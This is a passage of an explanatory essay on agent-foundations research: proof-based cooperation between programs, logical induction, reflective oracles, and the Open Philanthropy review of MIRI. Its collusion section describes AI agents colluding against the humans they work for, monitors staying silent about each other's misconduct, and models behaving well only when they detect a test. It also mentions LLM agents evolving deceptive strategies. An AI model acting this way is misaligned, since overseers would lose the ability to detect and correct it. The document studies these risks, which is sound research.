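PrudentBot could not do this well without checking how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent treats the agent itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. The agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both.

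No program, PrudentBot included, can be the best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. The researchers looked for a weaker sense in which some modal agent is optimal and did not find a satisfying one.

### Proofs of limited length

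These agents search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Critch studied FairBot$_k$, which considers only proofs of up to about $k$ characters and defects if it finds none. Let $\Box_k\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ has a proof within that limit, and let $p(k)$ be the sentence "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with itself". The code guarantees $\Box_k p(k) \to p(k)$ for every $k$. His bounded version of Löb's theorem then implies that $p(k)$ is provable for every $k$ above some threshold $\hat{k}$.

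This works because a single general argument covers all values of $k$. Applying it to a particular $k$ requires writing that number down, which takes roughly $\log k$ characters. The proof that FairBot$_k$ needs therefore grows much more slowly than its search limit, and fits once $k$ is large enough. Critch extended the result to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the other will cooperate, if their search limits are large enough and allow extra room for a longer opponent.

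He also considered a natural objection. If two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, then by the time one prints C, the other has finished reasoning, so it seems the first could have printed D and collected 3 points. But a program that would print D is a different program, and its opponent would have read that in its code. Critch takes this as a problem for causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes.

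The published argument had a gap. GPT-5.6 Sol found it and proposed a repair in July 2026, when Levine was using AI models to generate and audit open problems for mathematicians. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July. Levine calls the missing condition "internal domination", which presumably refers to steps where the proof replaces one length limit with a larger one. For such a step, the formal system must be able to prove that one function outgrows another; it is not enough for this to be true. For FairBot$_k$ the functions are simple, and the conclusion that two copies cooperate still holds.

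The theorem shows that a threshold for $k$ exists but doesn't give its value, and nobody knows how large it is. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so even a modest threshold could make a real search infeasible. Levine lists this as an open problem, asking how many symbols the shortest proof of the conclusion can need when Löb's hypothesis has a proof with $k$ symbols. He suggests starting with two explicit agents in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate.

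### Machine-checked proofs, and a problem for PrudentBot

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, so it is worth having a computer check them. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Colomban Duclaux and four co-authors that Levine cites, does this in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The paper covers all 45 possible pairings of nine programs. The authors first proved the outcomes by hand, and a pipeline of AI agents then proved 40 of the 45 again on its own.

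Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extended the work to twelve programs in November. They use PA with two added symbols for the actions. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by AI agents. About 96,000 of those lines establish a bound on how long a proof is needed to show that a sentence has a proof of a given length. Critch had assumed a stronger bound, expecting linear growth. The bound they proved grows as the sixteenth power of the given length, which is still enough for two copies of FairBot$_k$ to cooperate when $k$ is above some threshold.

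They also solved an open problem by determining how FairBot$_k$ and CupodBot play against each other. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, which makes it FairBot$_k$ with cooperation (C) and defection (D) exchanged. Exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must play opposite actions against each other. FairBot$_k$ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. By the same symmetry, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other because two copies of FairBot$_k$ cooperate, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting.

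PrudentBot fares worse with limited proofs. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for bounded programs with the right parameters. But PrudentBot has to verify that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and if the opponent is itself a proof-searcher, this means proving that a search fails. The original version can prove this by using PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues show that when both searches have the same limit, the outcome depends on whether the system can prove, in about $n$ symbols, that no proof of up to $n$ symbols leads to a contradiction, which is an open question. If it can't, bounded PrudentBot defects against itself and against FairBot$_k$. A larger limit for the second check might well solve this, but the results in the table above do not automatically hold for bounded programs. Of the 78 pairings Duclaux and colleagues study, 9 depend on questions of this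 kind.

### Running the opponent instead

A rival approach returns to simulation and uses a little randomness to prevent the infinite loop. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the code of a program from a 2019 paper by Caspar Oesterheld. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

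When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates unconditionally and the answer passes back up the chain, so both programs always cooperate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the chain has 100 runs on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points with probability $\varepsilon$ and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.02, so a program would lower its average score by switching to defection. With these payoffs, this holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

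Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust and less mind-bending than Löbian cooperation. Levine also reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have characterised the equilibria it can reach. The claim of robustness is plausible, because a program such as a large neural network can be easy to run even if nobody can prove anything useful about it. Simulation also needs no agreement about proof systems and has no unknown threshold. However, it gives up strict unexploitability, since a defector wins with probability $\varepsilon$, and making $\varepsilon$ smaller makes the runs longer. Duclaux and colleagues see less of a contrast between the two approaches, because a completed simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does.

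### Language models as players

In *osgt is weird*, a post on his website, Critch wrote that such results mattered mainly because they showed how counterintuitive open-source game theory can be. He wanted much more research on it before people built agents smart enough to read and write code. Language models now do both, so researchers can put them into these games directly.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested leading open- and closed-weight models on predicting what a given program will do and classifying its strategy. They also had language-model agents submit programs against each other, in pairs and in populations where successful strategies spread. The agents revised their programs over repeated games, and the strategies that emerged included ones that maximised the agent's own payoff, cooperative ones and deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner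 conclude that such games are a workable environment for studying and steering cooperation among models.

This experiment borrows the setting of visible source code, but apparently not the proof-based idea. The paper lists formal verifiability among the advantages of programs, though it evaluates only how well models understand code and what strategies they write. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) does use Löb's theorem, in an appendix, to derive that a pair of FairBots is an equilibrium. This derivation is theoretical and does not test whether a trained model can cooperate in this way.

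Language models have so far contributed to proof-based cooperation more by writing Lean proofs about FairBot$_k$ and related programs than by playing the games themselves. This line of work is at step 2 on the scale of uptake. Groups outside MIRI prove new theorems about it, but there is no documented case of one neural network cooperating with another because it proved something about that other network.

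### Collusion

Levine warns that AI agents which can read each other could collude against the humans they work for, in ways humans could neither match nor detect. Several safety methods rely on AI systems checking one another, for example by having one model report another's misconduct. If each model is tempted to report but both prefer mutual silence, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means staying silent, which the designers want to avoid.

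Duclaux and colleagues measured how this kind of cooperation depends on what the players can see. They simulated populations of eight simple programs, including FairBot$_k$, CupodBot and CooperateBot, in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. None of the programs was a language model. With fully visible code, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, and FairBot$_k$ survived in every one. The outcomes of two pairings depend on the open question about proof lengths. Under the opposite answer to the one assumed here, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

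They then gave each program only a probability distribution over its possible opponents. A program cooperated if it assigned enough probability to opponents it would cooperate with. Transparency ranged from 0, where the signal a program received revealed nothing about its opponent, to 1, where it identified the opponent exactly. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signal reflected how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population cooperated fully at 0.48. With a required probability of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. With a required probability of 1, programs needed full transparency to cooperate.

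A designer might prevent collusion by limiting what AI systems can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this works if each player could change its behaviour in any way without changing what the other observes. The outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. Human testers face the same limitation, because a model that can distinguish a test from real use can behave well in every test and differently in real use without the testers seeing the difference.

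The exact thresholds depend on eight hand-picked programs and are weak evidence about real systems. Two instances of one language model also differ from these programs in that they may know they share the same weights. This gives each a great deal of information about the other, even if neither could prove anything about what the other will do.

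## 2016: logical induction, or how to assign probabilities to unproved statements

FairBot and the parent at the dam act only on proofs, but most reasoners have to decide before they have one. Without a proof, a mathematician can still be fairly confident of the Riemann hypothesis, and a programmer can be fairly confident that a long calculation won't return zero. Both face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that already follow from what they know. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to assign probabilities under this uncertainty. The method treats beliefs as prices in a market and requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited money from them.

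### Why ordinary probability theory gives no guidance

Bayes's rule describes how to learn from an observation, such as seeing how a coin landed, but not how to learn from thinking. Thinking harder won't reveal the result of a coin toss that nobody has seen. It can help someone who is unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, because the digit can be calculated without observing anything.

The reason is a basic law of probability: if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, anything implies a true statement, so "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The laws of probability therefore describe someone who has already worked out every consequence of what they know. The statistician I. J. Good had seen this problem by 1950.

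Several people proposed relaxing the law so that it applies only after somebody has proved the implication. But this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is the problem to be solved.

Garrabrant and colleagues started from a traditional argument for the laws of probability. Anyone whose beliefs break these laws will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this standard is far too strict, since a bookmaker who has done a calculation can take money from anyone who hasn't. He and Ian Hacking wanted a weaker standard, and *Logical Induction* provides one by limiting the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can produce reasonably quickly.

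### Prices, traders and the criterion

A deductive process is a program that publishes theorems over time. By day $n$ it has published a finite set of sentences $D_n$. In the standard example, $D_n$ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

A market gives each sentence $\varphi$ a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 on each day $n$. This is the price in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a 75% belief that $\varphi$ is true.

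Each day, a trader sees that day's prices and all earlier ones, then places orders to buy or sell at that day's prices. It must work out its strategy for day $n$ in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$. Its orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so that a tiny change in price changes an order only slightly.

Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so the definition must value shares that never pay out. It uses every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in $D_n$ true. These assignments are the plausible worlds on day $n$. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a computable market that satisfies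 the criterion is a logical inductor.

If "1+1=2" cost 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, risking at most what it spent before the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents every day after that. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose PA proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but can't settle either half. Ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents cost $5, and together they are worth at least $10 in every world that remains plausible once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only on proof would estimate whether a sentence is provable. Valuing shares by consistent worlds instead makes the prices behave like probabilities of truth, with the prices of a sentence and its negation adding up to 1.

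### How to find the prices

It is not obvious that a logical inductor exists, because it must resist exploitation by infinitely many traders at once. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one in four steps.

1. **List the traders.** Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. Run each program for the time allowed, and if it has not produced a valid order, count that as no trade. Every efficient trader appears somewhere on this list. On day $n$, only the first $n$ take part.
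2. **Limit their budgets.** For each trader and each whole number $b$, make a copy whose orders shrink whenever they could push its losses past $b$ dollars in some plausible world.
3. **Combine them.** Add up all the copies' orders, giving weight $2^{-k-b}$ to the copy of trader number $k$ with budget $b$. The copies can then lose at most $2 between them. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its budgeted copies could too, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited after subtracting $2. The combined trader would therefore exploit the market as well, so it is the only one the market has to resist.
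4. **Set the prices.** Search for prices at which the combined trader's order for day $n$ can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Its gains over all days then add up to less than $1.

The last step is easiest to understand when the market prices only one sentence. If the trader would buy at some prices and sell at others, by continuity there is a price in between where it does neither. If it would buy at every price, the price is set at $1, where a buyer cannot profit, and if it would sell at every price, the price is set at zero. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer had already used this trick in 2005 in what they called defensive forecasting, where a forecaster looks at a betting strategy and then announces a probability that the strategy cannot beat. With many sentences, the prices affect each other, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this simple argument.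 Garrabrant and colleagues compare their market to a learning algorithm that Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock built out of betting agents in 2012.

The fourth step would fail without continuity. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi$ today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys $\chi$ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise would profit at every price, and no price would make it stop trading. A continuous trader has to trade less as the price approaches 50 cents, and at some price it stops trading.

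*Logical Induction* gives no figure for the running time of this algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and candidate prices. The running time is clearly enormous, because the algorithm tries candidate prices one after another, and to test each candidate it has to consider every combination of true and false for the sentences being traded. For 50 sentences there are about $10^{15}$ combinations, and the number doubles with every further sentence.

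### A distant digit of π

Let $s_n$ be the sentence "the digit of π at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. With the usual version of Ack, $s_3$ concerns the 61st decimal digit, which is a 5, while $s_4$ concerns a position whose number is far too long to write out. All these sentences are easy to state, and PA can prove or disprove each one, but nobody can hope to see the answer from $s_4$ on.

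Suppose the market prices the current sentence $s_n$ at 15 cents every day. A trader can sell one share, wait until the deductive process has computed the digit $s_n$ describes, then repeat with whichever sentence is current. If one digit in ten is a 7, the trader takes in 15 cents a share and pays out 10 on average. Its winnings grow without limit, so the market is not a logical inductor. If the price stayed at 6 cents, a trader could buy shares in the same way and make an average of 4 cents on each. Prices must approach 10 cents to prevent such gains.

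The trader has to wait because selling a share every day would leave it with a growing number of unsettled shares. In some plausible world all the unsettled digits are 7s, so its possible losses would have no limit and it would not count as exploiting the market.

The price of each sentence stays at 10 cents only until the deductive process computes the digit. Traders then buy or sell until the price goes to $1 or $0.

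The theorem behind this example assumes that the sequence is pseudorandom for the market's traders, which means that they have no efficient rule, even one that uses the prices, for picking out places where 7s are more or less common than one in ten. This is very plausible for π but unproved. If some trader found such a rule, the prices would come to reflect it.

### What follows from the criterion

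Philosophers and mathematicians had proposed many properties that a good method should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen. They designed their criterion to meet two of these, that the method be computable and that it be hard to exploit in practice. They then proved that ten more follow from it. This is the best argument that they found a good definition, because we wouldn't expect a definition made to fit a list of examples to imply so many properties it wasn't designed to have.

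Most of the proofs show that if prices lacked the property in question, some trader could get rich. Prices converge, for example, because a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents would earn a trader 20 cents on every swing. The limiting prices obey all the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

A logical inductor learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Convergence alone doesn't require this, since a program could give every sentence probability 0 and change this to 1 whenever a proof turned up. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, and each case can be proved only by running the program to the end. For large $n$, the inductor assigns a probability near 1 by day $n$ to the statement that the $n$th output is 0, 1 or 2, however much longer the $n$th run takes. Garrabrant and colleagues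 compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones. Even if the inductor can't tell which of the three outputs to expect, its probabilities for them approach a total of 1.

The forecaster is calibrated in the limit if the share of true sentences converges. Among sentences given a probability near 80%, for example, that share then approaches 80%. The share may not converge if the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether a whole block is true or false. A probability of 50% is right for each sentence, but after a long block of true ones, far more than half of the sentences so far are true. For such sequences, the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences comes close to the assigned probability infinitely often.

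A logical inductor's probability for a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. One such sentence is the statement that PA is consistent. The inductor comes to assign a high probability to the failure of any particular search for a contradiction in PA, but its probability that PA is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit.

A logical inductor can also form beliefs about its own beliefs. For example, each sentence in a series might claim that its own price on day $n$ will be below 80 cents. The inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents they will fall on. Christiano's reflection principle relied on a similar imprecision.

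The result closest to the problem of successors is self-trust. Roughly, it says

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > 0.95\big) \gtrsim 0.95.$$

If an inductor learns that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95%, it assigns at least about 95% now, even if it had thought the statement unlikely. This trust avoids the Löbian obstacle because it is approximate and holds only in the long run. It covers only the inductor's own later beliefs. Trusting a successor that has different observations or has to choose actions raises further questions.

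### What the guarantees leave out

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It is slow, and the logical induction criterion on its own guarantees nothing about a system's beliefs on any particular day. One of their theorems shows that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, even if every price on day 23 is set to zero.

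No program can calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to get close to 1. Suppose one could name, for any sentence and any level of confidence below 100%, a day after which the price stays above that level if the sentence is a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against higher and higher levels. Either a proof turns up, or the price is at or below one of the levels after the named day, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA.

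Logical inductors lack some of the seventeen properties altogether. One might want the probability of "every number has this property" to approach 1 as the examples pile up. Logical inductors don't do this when the general statement is unprovable. No computable method can do it while keeping its probabilities consistent in the limit, so the omission was a deliberate trade-off. The algorithm also fails the efficiency requirement and has no way to prioritise relevant questions. An agent deciding whether to open a sluice gate would want to spend its time on sentences about water, but a logical inductor works through everything.

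The prices are also hard to interpret. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, by the same five authors, acknowledges that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A price reflects which traders have done well so far, without giving reasons that a person could check. In his later work on heuristic arguments, Christiano looks for estimates that come with such reasons.

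### Who took it up

In *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of 12 September 2016, co-author Nate Soares described the algorithm as computable but inefficient. Mathematicians noticed the paper that same month, when *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, a post on the category theory blog The n-Category Café, presented the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. The University of Cambridge listed a talk, *Logical Induction*, that would cover the construction and its implications for value alignment. A shorter version of the paper appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge. Funders also took the paper into account when reviewing MIRI.

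Later theorists have treated logical induction as a standard reference. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty and restates it as an ordinary prediction market with inventory accounts. The paper also notes a quirk of the original, in which a trader sees all the prices at once, so its demand for one sentence can depend on the price of another.

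Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the idea from beliefs to decisions in a 2023 paper on bounded inductive rationality. Their agent faces a series of decision problems, which may include bets on remote digits of π or games against other agents. Each hypothesis recommends an action and predicts a reward. A rational agent, in their sense, must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions are borne out. Such an agent learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at its average payoff. The paper also characterises the strategies that such agents can settle on when they play each other. The theory partly fills a gap in logical induction because it covers choices, but its guarantees also concern the long run.

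Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) address a closely related problem in philosophy in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. Hilary Putnam wanted a logic of induction whose language could express real scientific hypotheses and whose probabilities a machine could use. Mercier and colleagues show that these aims conflict once the language includes arithmetic. In the established framework of Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define those probabilities, then "has probability 1" would define truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. When they weaken the framework so that probabilities depend on what is provable instead of what is true, arithmetic can define the probabilities, but they are still not computable.

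The same is true of a logical inductor's limiting prices. A program can compute the prices on any given day, but no program can compute the limit to any desired precision. If one could, it could go through the sentences of arithmetic and accept each sentence or its negation, always choosing one that had positive probability jointly with the earlier choices. The result would be a computable, consistent and complete extension of PA, which the incompleteness theorems rule out. Logical induction meets Putnam's two demands only by giving up a single, finished set of probabilities.

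This puts logical induction at step 2 on the scale of uptake. Alex Flint published a Python version in 2022 to explain the algorithm to software engineers, but apparently nobody has documented applying a logical inductor to a trained network. One reason may be that, by the theorem about day 23, any finite record of prices is compatible with the criterion, so no experiment could show that a model violates it. Since a language model assigns probabilities, one could still look for traders that beat it, and finding one might be informative.

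### Predictors that are part of what they predict

A logical inductor can reason about its own prices because sentences about them are ordinary sentences of arithmetic. In another line of work with roots at MIRI, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015, which let predictors reason about each other. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The answer must be correct if the probability is above or below $p$, and may be random if it is exactly $p$. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the oracle's answer. The only consistent solution is that the probability is exactly one half and the oracle answers at random.

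*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), by a largely Google-based team, uses them in a theory of several learning agents. Standard reinforcement learning leaves the agent out of the world it models, which is especially awkward when that world contains other agents trying to predict it. In the paper's theory, agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as what they will observe.

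An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, such an agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. FairBot needs its opponent's source code and a proof to cooperate, whereas these agents need only a justified belief that the other agent is similar. Meulemans and colleagues also show that a prior favouring simple universes gives agents some of this belief from the start, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

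Their guarantees depend on the true universe being among the agent's hypotheses, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet because an ideal predictor that considers every computable universe is not itself computable, so its hypotheses leave out any universe that contains it. Reflective oracles solve this problem because they can answer questions about predictors that use them. When the condition is met, the agents converge to approximate equilibria, in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that this is a useful idealisation of agents built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together.

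In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a PIBBSS fellowship project, Kusum (2026) asks whether such a predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of its data. Her example is a string of bits in which every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Solomonoff induction, the classical ideal of prediction, mixes all computable hypotheses and gives simpler ones more weight. Other researchers had shown that its unnormalised form can fail to learn even this rule.

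Kusum's predictor does learn the rule for the even bits. Her proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. The oracle allows the predictor's mixture to include this hypothesis. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's loss only by an amount that depends on the length of the rule's description. Since the two make the same forecasts for the odd bits, the predictor must eventually predict the even bits about as well as the hypothesis does. She derives a form of calibration from the same comparison.

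A trader in a logical inductor can specialise in a similar way by betting on the even bits and ignoring the rest. The main difference is that a logical inductor is an ordinary program, however slow, whereas a reflective oracle is at best limit computable. This means a program can keep revising its answers until they are right, but nobody can tell in general when that has happened.

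## 2016–2024: the dispute over proof-based alignment research

Logical induction, the tiling agents and the programs that cooperate by proof came largely out of MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit with a budget of about $2 million in 2016. Outsiders found its research hard to judge because little of it fitted an academic subfield. The most thorough attempt to judge it came from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which was deciding in 2016 how much to give MIRI.

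### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months, with some preference for work by newer staff. MIRI sent five, four on logical uncertainty and one on systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews, and the programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

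The fifth result, logical induction, was MIRI's best work of the period, but the outside reviewers did not see it. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person.

They found the rest technically non-trivial but mostly unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared all the work reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low estimate of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative", and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

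Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 instead. Its reasons for giving anything had little to do with MIRI's theorems. MIRI had described the alignment problem early and in detail, it drew technical people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

### Faults in the proofs and doubts about their use

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) let readers separate complaints about the mathematics from complaints about its purpose. Only one paper drew serious objections to its proofs, and it concerned a forecaster that predicts the results of computations and learns the answers after increasingly long delays. One outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem but suspected that they could be fixed. Jessica Taylor, a co-author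 at MIRI, later published clarifications. The other outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

The first reviewer's deeper complaint was also that the paper allowed infinitely many forecasting strategies and unlimited computing power, although the question arises only because computing power is limited. The reviewer called this "intriguing if not self-defeating".

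The second paper, *Inductive Coherence*, gave an earlier method for assigning probabilities to unproved sentences. An outside reviewer accepted the theorems but objected that the algorithm takes doubly exponential time, and suspected that nobody could tell in general how close its current answer was to its final one. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers argued that the guarantee was of the wrong kind for safety. A system can satisfy the paper's criterion and still be certain of something unproved, as long as more computing would eventually correct it, while one that misses a pattern can be safe if it is suitably uncertain. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a common training method's tendency to overestimate the value of its options.

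The third paper got the best reviews, which also show most clearly that reviewers judged quality and relevance separately. Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had formalised a version of the successor problem in HOL, a system for machine-checked proofs. Their software proves principles that let one proof-checker trust another to any chosen finite depth, assuming that enough extremely large infinite sets exist. The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project, and called the results an important milestone. An adviser found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but wrote that "we probably don't live in a world where this particular problem is an issue", because real agents would reason mainly by heuristics.

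### MIRI's answer

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, agreed with much of this. Before the reviews began, he had estimated a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would rate *Inductive Coherence* as good, and an 8% chance for the paper on delays. He thought neither was compelling alone. The first respected logical relations between sentences and the second learned statistical patterns, but the simple methods for each turned out to be incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction. He counted an algorithm with doubly exponential running time as progress because earlier ideal methods were not computable at all.

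Soares also denied that MIRI wanted to build AI systems out of theorem provers. He did not expect practical AI to be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it was the best existing tool for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7", and MIRI wanted to find out what good reasoning is under logical uncertainty. In his view, heuristics did not remove the problem, because a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably won't work well either.

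Yudkowsky had explained the aim in an email before the reviews. His example was an AI's off switch, which people joke might be dangerous to hold. He wrote that progress means first noticing that making an AI indifferent to the use of its switch is an open problem, then solving the problem for unlimited computing power, and only much later making the solution work in a real system. He expected the core of each useful idea to take about three paragraphs to explain, and he took hard proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around" in a confusing subject.

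On this account, how long a graduate student would need for a proof is the wrong thing to measure. That is a reasonable reply to the reviewers who found the results easy, but it makes MIRI's progress very hard for outsiders to check, because a good simple idea looks obvious once somebody has stated it.

Soares identified two remaining disagreements with the advisers. He thought that aligning a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than they expected, and that basic research had a better chance than they believed of changing which kind of advanced AI came first.

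### Dewey's doubts

Daniel Dewey made the most careful published case against the programme in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for its work on logical uncertainty, decision theory, trust in successors and related problems. Dewey understood it as a search for complete, principled descriptions of how an AI system should reason and decide. He accepted much of MIRI's argument, including that existing formal theories were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic.

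He mainly doubted whether the descriptions would apply to real systems. He knew of no case where a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but nobody seemed to have applied it. He estimated a roughly 25% chance that MIRI's work would apply to advanced AI.

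Dewey also took the shortage of supporters among AI researchers as evidence against the research. He considered whether MIRI had simply communicated badly, and one example supported that explanation. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a handful of philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely spoke well of it, and he had found no comparable group for the rest of the research. AI researchers had also shown interest in other problems that MIRI raised, such as how to specify values.

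Finally, Dewey thought it would be better for an AI to learn to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. He thought the AI would not need a perfect model of human judgement, since even a poor one would reflect that people don't want to be killed and would rather be asked first. Given this alternative, he put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's programme would significantly help at about 10%, compared with 20% if there were little other alignment research. He still wanted to fund the programme at about its existing size, because few others would.

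Soares replied in the comments that small early choices can cause serious problems later. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes was a better guide to the value of basic theory than AIXI, which mostly combined ideas the field already had.

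Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better mainly because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his approach was concrete enough to write as code, which made it easier to criticise, and that logical inductors had reliability problems much like those of machine learning. The same commenter noted that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment methods based on it. This is a fair criticism of the panel, but it applies less to Christiano, who had started out on MIRI's approach and left it.

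One commenter objected to the lack of experiments, saying he would pay more attention once a safety theory came with an experiment that could disprove it. Dewey thought such tests might be possible. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, has to estimate the result of a search too large to finish, which is a kind of logical uncertainty, so MIRI's theory might help explain how AlphaGo could fail. Checking whether it did would have been a good test of the theory's relevance.

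Dewey had said that much of his remaining hope depended on advanced AI looking unlike the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, which supports him on this point. This does not settle his disagreement with Soares, because Soares had never expected AI to be built from logic.

### One favourable review

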